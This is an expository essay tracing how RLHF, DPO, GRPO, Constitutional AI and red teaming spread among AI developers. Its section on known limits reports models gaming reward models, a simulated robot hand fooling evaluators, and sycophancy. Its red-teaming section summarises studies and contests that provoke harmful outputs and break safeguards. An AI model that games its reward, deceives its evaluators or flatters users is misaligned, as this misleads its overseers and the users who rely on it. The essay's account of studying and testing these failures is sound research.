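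Most of this shows that InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some respects, which is a low bar. For toxicity, the paper also compares RLHF with a supervised model that had no reinforcement learning. That model was the least toxic of the models, but also the least popular with the contractors in that test, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it wrote very short or broken answers. Still, on this measure the extra stages of RLHF made the product better but somewhat more toxic.

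Anthropic's 2022 work addressed safety more directly. Its contractors compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for the harmlessness comparisons they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies. Lambert cites the work as an early demonstration that RLHF could make a model both helpful and harmless. A lab that adopted RLHF for safety in 2022 therefore had some public evidence to support its choice, though far less than a lab that wanted a better assistant.

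### Doubt, then adoption

OpenAI said ChatGPT used "the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in data collection. The method had hardly changed since March 2022, but many more people were now paying attention to it. According to Lambert, RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023.

Many companies nevertheless doubted that they needed RLHF. University groups and small companies had built something resembling ChatGPT by training Meta's freely available LLaMA model to imitate good answers, many of them written by other models. "Instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. *LIMA*, a paper by researchers at Meta and other institutions, proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge before post-training and needs only a small set of good examples to learn the right style.

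Much of the doubt came from cost. Lambert estimates that human preference data required a budget of $100,000 to $1 million, which most open projects could not afford. He also thinks the sceptics relied on the wrong tests. A few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's scores on simple chat benchmarks, but the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks.

Meta did not rely on imitation alone. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, it collected about 1.4 million comparisons, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about this kind of training. While it waited for its own data, Meta first trained its reward models on public datasets, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. Free data from the early sponsors thus made RLHF easier for a competitor to adopt, whatever effect their publicity had.

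Preference training then became easier for everyone else, because DPO learns directly from preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. Lambert says that training on preferences became a basic requirement for a good model in late 2023. He is not a neutral witness, since he built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT came out and released many models trained this way. But his history is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply copied ChatGPT, because many companies spent the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, looking for a way to avoid RLHF.

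The approach that became standard was also broader than the 2022 recipe. Chalkidis found that Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 used DPO instead of PPO, and that developers increasingly train on feedback from AI models, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Lambert divides current post-training into three main parts. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the format of a conversation, RLHF and related methods teach it style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Most new research is on the third part, which reuses much of the software and many of the ideas that labs developed for RLHF.

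### Would it have happened anyway?

In early 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF against critics in the AI safety community, who thought it had mainly helped companies sell AI. He said RLHF had not been very important to profits up to that point, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, anyone could talk to it directly, and the public had not noticed how capable language models had become. He thought a version with only supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

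He also expected that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He argued that working on it early let safety researchers start sooner on the problems it doesn't solve, and gave developers a cleaner method than the improvised fixes they would otherwise have used.

One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had raised investment in AI by something like $10 billion. The critic argued that RLHF had made language models easier to sell by curbing their tendency to say embarrassing things, and had brought powerful AI closer. The critic doubted that others would soon have done the same, since hardly any lab besides Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had built the necessary system in the years after GPT-3. Others argued instead that if companies were bound to develop RLHF for commercial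 reasons, safety researchers should have left it to them and worked on something more neglected.

The claim that RLHF was almost the only difference is too strong. As Christiano pointed out, OpenAI had also improved the underlying model considerably between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But his claim that imitation works nearly as well seems to conflict with OpenAI's test, in which contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time. The claim and the test result could both be right, because a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answer was. People would choose a slightly better answer every time if the difference were easy to see.

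The two sides also argued over Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. The critic guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and blamed its behaviour on that. Another participant replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggested poor data. It is hard to conclude much from the case without knowing how Microsoft trained Sydney.

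The later history suggests that both explanations are partly right. In 2023 developers widely tried imitation, a cheaper alternative, and then moved to training on preferences, which suggests that preference training offered something imitation did not. This supports the view that RLHF's commercial value would eventually have brought it into use, though we can't tell how much later. If Christiano is right about what researchers believed before 2017, OpenAI's sponsorship made the most difference between 2017 and 2020, when it paid for experiments that few others thought worth running. ChatGPT's publicity came after the method had been shown to work but before most companies were convinced that they needed it.

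### Known limits

Midway through this period of doubt, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a broad survey that listed 23 problems with the method. They judged 13 to be tractable, meaning that better versions of RLHF could address them, and 10 to be fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a different method.

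| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative evaluators; evaluators with harmful opinions; deliberate sabotage of the data; careless mistakes; missing information; badly chosen examples | People judge difficult tasks poorly; models can mislead them; good data costs more; detailed feedback takes more effort |
| Reward model | Checking a reward model is difficult and expensive | One score can't capture a person's values; one score can't represent a diverse society; the reward model may learn the wrong lesson from correct data; models exploit its errors |
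| Trained model | Reinforcement learning is unstable; attackers can find weaknesses; biases of the starting model persist; answers become less varied | A model may behave badly in new situations even after correct rewards; the best strategies for many goals involve gaining power |
| Training both together | Errors in the reward model can build up; it is hard to know when to collect new feedback | |

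Some of these problems come from asking people which of two answers they prefer. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value one kind of answer at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, where they overlook its merits. The second kind is worth 4 on average, but evaluators prefer the first 60% of the time, so RLHF will favour the first. Anthropic and Meta both asked their contractors how strongly they preferred an answer, which could ease this problem. According to Chalkidis, Meta used this information to train Llama 2's reward models, while Anthropic used it only to discard the weakest preferences.

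A more serious problem is that RLHF rewards whatever evaluators approve of. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object, which made it look to evaluators as if it were grasping the object. In another, people checking summaries written by a language model missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A chatbot can similarly win approval by sounding confident or by agreeing with the user, which is known as sycophancy. Casper and colleagues noted that models can be sycophantic before RLHF too, and that nobody had established how much RLHF contributes.

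They also pointed out that RLHF seems to improve a system's average behaviour, while its effect on the worst behaviour is unclear. Models trained with RLHF had leaked private information and invented facts, and users could talk them out of their restrictions. This matters for a technique with a reputation for safety, because a rare failure may do more harm than many slightly worse answers. An online essay, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, argues that RLHF's success does not show alignment to be tractable, because alignment is not a single trait that rises as a model does more things people like. Casper and colleagues were more moderate, and recommended using RLHF alongside other safeguards that fail in different ways.

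Later work has confirmed several of the fundamental problems. In 2026, Lambert still considered it inevitable that models would over-optimise an imperfect reward model, raising their scores in ways people don't want. The penalty for drifting limits the damage. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by replacing the reward model with an automatic check, which fits the prediction that a real solution would no longer be RLHF. Lambert also reports that RLHF can favour answers just because they are longer.

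Sycophancy has also persisted. In August 2025, more than two years after researchers documented the problem, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It is also difficult to serve a diverse society with one score. Chalkidis found plenty of research on models that accommodate different groups' values, but no sign that the major developers had put it into practice.

Progress has been clearer on the tractable problems. Training is more dependable than Casper and colleagues found it, at least for experienced teams, and Lambert observes that reinforcement learning now tends to leave a model's other abilities intact. AI feedback has made data much cheaper, but it introduces its own errors. In three experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, people disagreed with the AI's judgements in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases.

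### What developers still disclose

Casper and colleagues proposed that companies should publish, or at least show to auditors, how they chose their evaluators, what feedback they collected, how they tested the reward model and what failures they expected. Since then most companies have disclosed less. Chalkidis graded the documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) from 0 to 4 on each of ten questions, such as who chose the training objectives and how the company recruited its labellers. The early papers on GPT, Claude and Llama contained high-quality information, but later documents contained little or none. The reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain whether or how the companies used human preference data.

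Chalkidis thinks secrecy between competitors is a less important explanation than three others. Companies now write mostly about new abilities such as reasoning, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and they have replaced much of it with AI feedback.

The survey also contains a clear case of imitation. The developers of all six families pursue some version of three goals, helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021. They chose these goals because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from an AI system. Chalkidis found that no developer had seriously challenged or altered them in the four years since. InstructGPT at least beat several alternatives in a test before other companies adopted its method, but none of the documents in the survey reports a comparable test of the three goals.

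## Why did DPO and GRPO spread when most other RLHF variants did not?

Researchers have published dozens of variants of RLHF since InstructGPT, but developers use only a few of them. DPO, from Stanford University, and GRPO, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, are the most successful. Each removes a large model from the training process, which makes training cheaper and simpler. Each spread after someone used it to build a model that other developers wanted to imitate. Neither sponsor was among the largest AI companies, and a similar method from Google did not spread. Ease of use and a convincing demonstration explain the spread of DPO and GRPO better than the sponsor's size does, and safety had little to do with it.

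### DPO: preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model directly on people's choices, with no reward model or PPO. They started from the RLHF objective, the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the supervised model, which has a known exact solution:

p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

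The ideal model p* starts from the supervised model's probabilities p₀ and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Calculating it would mean scoring every answer the model could write, so the formula is little use for training as it stands. But it also works in reverse. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ p*(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

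In the earlier example, RLHF with β = 1 raised the probability of the helpful answer from 10% to 23% and lowered that of the curt one from 90% to 77%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.84 and −0.16. They differ by 1, so the reward model must have scored the helpful answer 1 point higher. Anyone who has the language models from before and after RLHF can work out the difference in reward without seeing the reward model.

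That difference is all the Bradley-Terry formula needs. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out, and the loss for one pair of answers is

−log σ( β log [ p(w|x) / p₀(w|x) ] − β log [ p(l|x) / p₀(l|x) ] )

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-ratio is +2 and the rejected answer's is −1. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance that people prefer the first answer, and the loss is 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

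PPO usually requires four models: the model being trained, the supervised model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts rewards. It also has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the first two models and a fixed set of preference pairs. The DPO loss takes four lines of code in Lambert's book on RLHF.

This simplicity limits standard DPO to learning from answers that someone has already collected, often from other models. Its training objective also depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. According to Lambert, training often makes both answers less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one, and this may shift probability towards answers that nobody has rated. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

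### What Stanford had shown

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which were unlike the training data, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

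The comparison with PPO was weaker for dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model trained with PPO but could not get it to outperform an untuned base model. As a stand-in, they generated 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better and needed much less computation to produce an answer. The training data for this test included people's judgements of harmlessness, but GPT-4 judged the answers on helpfulness. A developer reading the paper in 2023 would have learned that DPO was simple and made small models' answers more popular, but not whether it made the models safer.

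Stanford programmes and the US Office of Naval Research supported the work on DPO. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed indirectly by releasing the preference data used in its summarisation and dialogue tests.

### Five months of little interest

Google researchers published a similar method, SLiC-HF, in the same month as DPO. Lambert calls SLiC-HF the first modern algorithm of this type and says it failed to catch on for a combination of reasons that are hard to separate. If a sponsor's size decided which methods spread, SLiC-HF should have spread more widely than DPO, though this is only one case.

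DPO did not catch on immediately either. Developers first had to work out what data to use. They also had to find the right learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and Lambert recalls that it was surprisingly low. The breakthrough was Zephyr-Beta, a small chatbot released in October 2023 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Zephyr* (2023) gives an example of how DPO changed the model's tone. When a user asked for a roast, the version without DPO mocked the user's taste in music and their burnt chicken, while the DPO version was more polite and offered "constructive criticism" instead of the roast.

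A month later the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released Tülu 2, a set of models described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). The largest one trained with DPO had 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as any in the Stanford tests. Developers now had settings that worked and models they could download, although the theory behind DPO had not changed since May. Because they could test DPO themselves, an information cascade is an unlikely explanation for its spread.

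Hugging Face also maintained TRL, a free library of post-training software that predated DPO. Once TRL supported DPO, teams that already used the library could try the method without writing their own code. Shared datasets also helped. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the public collections of preference pairs as essential building blocks for many open models, and attributes DPO's popularity to its efficiency and simplicity. Much of this history comes from Lambert, who worked on Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and TRL himself.

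The largest companies adopted DPO after it was already popular with smaller developers. In 2024, Meta used it for Llama 3 and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 4. Meta reported that it had also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less computing power and produced models that were better at following instructions.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both found that well-run PPO did somewhat better than DPO. Lambert reviews several such studies and puts DPO "a hair behind". He still recommends that most people start with DPO, because it lets them run experiments quickly and the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. DPO seems to have stayed in use because it was nearly as good as PPO and much easier to run.

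### GRPO: scoring answers against each other

GRPO removes a different model, the value model. PPO uses the value model to predict a baseline, roughly the reward expected at each point in an answer, and compares the actual reward with that baseline. The value model is typically about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train because it has to make a prediction at every word or part of a word, while the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

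*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, replaces the prediction with an average. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets the score

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a maths question four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, it scores +1.73 and the others score −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the comparison does not change the model.

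DeepSeek applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 144,000 questions and 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which has competition problems. In a test on a smaller model, GRPO also beat two methods that train a model on its own correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* gave developers good evidence that GRPO used less memory than PPO, the method it replaced. But it does not report a comparison with PPO, so it gave them little evidence that GRPO trained better models.

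The paper also found that when the model answered a question many times, its most common answer was right more often after the training, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not rise. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on questions it could already sometimes answer correctly.

### What DeepSeek-R1 added

GRPO became popular after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. *DeepSeekMath* had used a trained reward model to score them. Ai2 had already used RLVR on about 10,000 prompts for Tülu 3 in November 2024, but DeepSeek used it on a much larger scale.

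R1's training had four stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, which it had collected from an earlier model and filtered. It then ran RLVR on reasoning problems until scores stopped improving. Next, it used the resulting model to produce about 800,000 more examples, three quarters of them on reasoning, and trained on those. The last stage combined RLVR with reward models for general preferences, which were necessary because a program can check a sum or run code but cannot test whether a reply is kind or dangerous.

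Other developers took up GRPO quickly. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey from March, already describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to teach a model to repair software. SWE-RL based the reward on how closely the model's fix matched the programmers' own, and the trained model solved 41% of the problems in a well-known test. In October, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributed GRPO's popularity to "its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1".

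R1 made GRPO prominent and provided some evidence for it. It showed that a training recipe containing GRPO could produce one of the best reasoning models in the world, which a 7-billion-parameter maths model could not have shown. But R1 also had a strong base model, carefully filtered examples and rewards that were hard to fool, so its success didn't show how much GRPO contributed. R1 was therefore good evidence for copying the whole recipe, but much weaker evidence for taking only GRPO and applying it to another task.

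Openness also mattered. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 four months before R1 but did not explain in any detail how it had trained it. Outsiders therefore couldn't copy the method, and OpenAI's fame and size were not enough to make it the standard. DeepSeek published its method for R1, and Lambert calls this the clearest documentation of how to train such a model. Alibaba followed much the same recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, as did Xiaomi for a small one.

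Developers also modified GRPO when they adopted it. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a modified version, DAPO, that discards any question on which the answers are all right or all wrong. It also drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to encourage exploration. Some researchers suspected that the length of answers or the difficulty of questions biased GRPO's scoring, and Mistral and Xiaomi changed how they averaged over groups.

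The same pattern may be repeating with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a developer trains several specialist models and uses them to teach a single model as it practises on its own answers. According to Lambert, Xiaomi was the first to document the modern version, and by late 2026 Nvidia and DeepSeek were among those using it. Labs are still far from unanimous about it.

### Constitutional AI and labels from machines

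Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, changes who supplies the preferences and can be combined with PPO or DPO. In the first stage of Anthropic's original version, the model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written principle, and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle. These judgements replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In Anthropic's comparisons, people found the resulting models less harmful than ordinary RLHF models that were about as helpful.

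Unlike DPO and GRPO, Constitutional AI thus had a safety comparison that its sponsor published before other developers adopted the idea. But the part of the idea that spread most widely was the use of AI judges, often for purposes that had little to do with harm. Lambert reports that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, a leading AI model chose the preferred and rejected responses. UltraFeedback, the first of these datasets, relied on GPT-4, and Ai2 expanded this approach for Tülu 3.

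Developers used AI feedback mostly for practical reasons. Rafailov and colleagues cite Constitutional AI as a way to generate preference data when people provide only a written rubric. Lambert recommends artificial preference data because it is simple to use and gives strong performance. Some developers have since adopted a method that needs neither an AI judge nor written principles. For models released in 2025, Hugging Face and Ai2 independently took their preferred answers from a large Qwen model and their rejected answers from a tiny one, on the theory that a clear gap in quality matters more than where the answers come from.

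AI judges are reasonably accurate on some tasks. In the Stanford study, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between DPO and PPO summaries 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. But with the simpler instructions, it favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Lambert says that models such as GPT-4 also tend to prefer text resembling their own. Djuhera and colleagues checked four general datasets with a separate reward model, which agreed with the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes, but training on those pairs made results worse.

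### Were the unsuccessful variants any worse?

If DPO had beaten its rivals on merit, we would expect it to outperform them in a fair test. Li (2026) ran the largest such test of DPO's variants in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain DPO and 19 modified versions, five times each, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. The software, data and most settings were identical, and the five runs of each method were supposed to differ only in their random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples.

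No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, at 38.2%. SimPO drops the comparison with the supervised model and corrects for answer length instead. Li compares the result to the finding of a 2018 study of image-generating networks that most published improvements on the original design disappeared under equal conditions.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good, however. Nineteen comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, so Li set a much stricter threshold of 0.26%. The best variant, ORPO, gained 4.1 points over DPO with a p-value of 0.013, so a difference at least that large would arise about 1.3% of the time if the two methods were equally good. That would have counted as significant in a study of ORPO alone. Li states that five runs gave an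 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, but that can't be right if a four-point gain missed the threshold.

A software bug also affected the seeds. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with identical training loss, although their test scores varied for reasons Li does not explain. Li fixed the bug and reran five of the main methods three times each. In these reruns, every run of a variant called IPO beat every run of DPO by more than two points.

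The test ran each variant with its published default settings. This was fair in one sense, but DPO itself made little impression until developers found the right learning rate, and a similar test in the summer of 2023 might have led people to dismiss it. Some of the 19 variants may also need better settings before a model demonstrates their value, as Zephyr did for DPO.

Li also compared methods on larger models. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the expected format, while lenient scoring accepts the number anywhere in the reply. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

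| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO goes from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, and Li concludes that rankings on small models do not predict rankings on larger ones. But SimPO loses that lead under lenient scoring, where DPO is best and SimPO is second to last, so SimPO may have learned to format its answers well more than to solve the problems. The larger model's results also come from effectively one run per method, using a form of training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

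At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored highest, with 58.0%, but it took about six times as long to train as supervised fine-tuning. Li did not report a result for PPO, the method GRPO replaced, so the study does not show whether GRPO is better.

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of the main methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but only about half a point apart on the harder MATH benchmark and on three tests of general reasoning. None of these tests measures safety. All the models belong to the Qwen family, and the preference data came from the model's own attempts at maths problems rather than from people.

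If most variants are about as good as DPO, developers lose little by sticking with it. An early start and ready-made code could then explain why DPO spread, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. The results are compatible with this explanation but can't confirm it, since they can't rule out gains of several points over DPO. They also provide no evidence that DPO spread because it was the best of its family.

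The choice of data can make a larger difference than the choice between similar algorithms. Djuhera and colleagues kept the training method fixed and varied the DPO dataset. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best of five public datasets raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 3.9 points, and the worst raised it by 0.1. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 9.9 points. A dataset of only programming tasks raised the Llama model's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points, but a Qwen model's by only 0.5. A higher score on TruthfulQA may therefore reflect something other than greater honesty.

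Researchers still test the defaults against alternatives. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose DPO as the basis for adapting models to individual users after finding it more stable than its variants and better at the task. Plain GRPO has also performed fairly well. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained with it solved 66.2% of maths problems within four attempts, compared with 65.1% and 63.7% for two earlier variants and 68.3% for the paper's new variant.

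## How did red teaming become the expected safety test?

Red teaming became standard in 2023, when the leading labs described it in their reports on new models and promised the White House to do it. By then there was good evidence that red teams find harmful behaviour that other tests miss, but hardly any evidence about which kind of red team finds the most. Large companies paid for the best-known early studies, but the two most popular free tools began outside those companies, which took them on after the tools had attracted users.

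### From war games to language models

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for a group that stood in for the Soviet Union, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security specialists later borrowed the term. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft, their employer, set up an AI red team in 2018. At first the team looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool the predictive models of the time.

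A chatbot is harder to test because its users can type anything, so the developer can't list all the ways it might fail. One approach is to hire experts. OpenAI recruited specialists in particular kinds of harm to probe its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and then did the same for GPT-4. Experts usually get more time than other testers, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. They can tell whether an answer about chemistry is really dangerous, which most people can't. But the company picks the experts, and its choice affects which risks they examine. Microsoft now looks for some of its experts through an alliance with universities and regional specialists (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

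### Two studies from 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, replaced the human testers with a language model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write 500,000 questions that might open a conversation. A chatbot also based on Gopher answered them, and a smaller model flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive answers, the share rose above 40%, but the questions mostly exploited a single weakness, and 78% of them contained the same word.

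The study also compared the machine's questions with 2,598 written by people whom Xu and co-workers had paid to provoke chatbots in an earlier project. One version of the machine matched the people in how often it provoked an offensive answer and in how varied its questions were. About 36% of the people's questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine's, and Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different faults.

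This was the closest to a fair comparison between formats in 2022, and it favoured the machine. The people had written their questions for other chatbots, all less than a hundredth of Gopher's size, and had no chance to adapt to Gopher. The comparison also ignored cost and counted offensive answers without measuring how much harm each might do.

Anthropic used people on a larger scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers, people paid to do short online tasks. The workers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. At each turn, they chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and after each attempt they rated their success from 0 to 4.

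The workers did not know which of several models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and in four types:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a long prompt showing it how to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model that wrote sixteen replies and showed the worker the two that a reward model rated least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

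The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend. The sixteen-reply models resisted best overall, although they often did so by dodging the question. Red teaming also showed that the prompt gave little protection, which surprised the researchers because it had worked well in their earlier tests on fixed lists of inputs.

Anthropic also used the workers' choices between replies to train the reward model behind its safer assistants. A lab already using RLHF therefore had a practical reason to pay for red teaming, because it provided training data as well as a test.

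The crowd had clear limits. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few of them filled in a template repeatedly because they were paid by the task. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among them and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.55 among the reviewers alone when they only had to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Nobody in the crowd attacked the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of successful attack that was missing from the crowd's data. This suggests that insiders notice things a crowd misses, but Ganguli and colleagues did not measure the difference, and they left a systematic comparison of human and automated red teaming to future work.

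### Hackers and the White House

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT came out. Nine months later, 2,244 people tried it at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They attacked models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and the conference's AI Village organised the event on a platform built by Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* names the White House and several technology companies as sponsors.

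Contestants had 50 minutes to work through 21 tasks. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 17,469 conversations of about nine messages each. An event like this tests what a motivated visitor can do in under an hour, so it is good at finding faults that are easy to trigger but much less likely to find those that require a week of work or a degree in biology.

Later public events changed the task. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "less flashy" sequel in which participants used the British government's Inspect software to practise reporting flaws in a single model. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reports on a contest with $300,000 in prizes for breaking the safeguards of AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

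The government had meanwhile made red teaming nearly obligatory. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, voluntarily promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would red team their models. President Biden's executive order on AI that October mentioned red teaming eight times and directed federal agencies to write guidelines for it. People in the field already largely supported the practice. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and co-workers in which 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that labs should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

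By the time the White House endorsed red teaming, leading labs including DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had each published some account of doing it to their own models. So official pressure can't explain why these labs began, though it probably helps explain why others were expected to follow. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and companies have kept red teaming since.

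### "Security theater"

By the time of the executive order, red teaming still had no settled meaning. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined 104 research papers and six exercises from 2022 and 2023, which covered Gopher, two versions of Claude, GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the DEF CON event. They found no agreement on what to test, who should test it, how long to spend or what to publish. The order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which would cover almost any test. Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting such a vague practice as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people more than it protects them.

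The evidence on disclosure is strong. Only three of the six reports gave examples of the harmful behaviour testers found, and only Anthropic's crowdworker study released all its attacks. None gave the full cost, so an outsider could not work out how many faults testers found per dollar with each format. Companies rarely said whether their fixes had worked.

None of the six exercises led a company to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues suggest this is because employees have an interest in the launch going ahead, and outsiders who might recommend against it usually can't stop it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, and a company that shelved a model after testing it would have little reason to tell anyone.

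They saw some value in red teaming, because in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But they had no basis for saying that one format did this better than another, and they called for guidelines on whether insiders or outsiders do red teaming best and at what stage.

The vagueness of the term "red teaming" probably helped the practice to spread. A company can truthfully say that it red teams its models whether it has hired experts for six months or given crowdworkers half an hour each, so it can satisfy regulators and customers with as much or as little effort as it chooses. This fits Powell's prediction that organisations imitate one another most when success is hard to measure, since the labs agreed on the name of the practice long before they agreed on what it involved.

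### Microsoft's reply

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and answer it from their team's experience of more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. They argue that critics are wrong to expect red teaming to work like a benchmark, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish.

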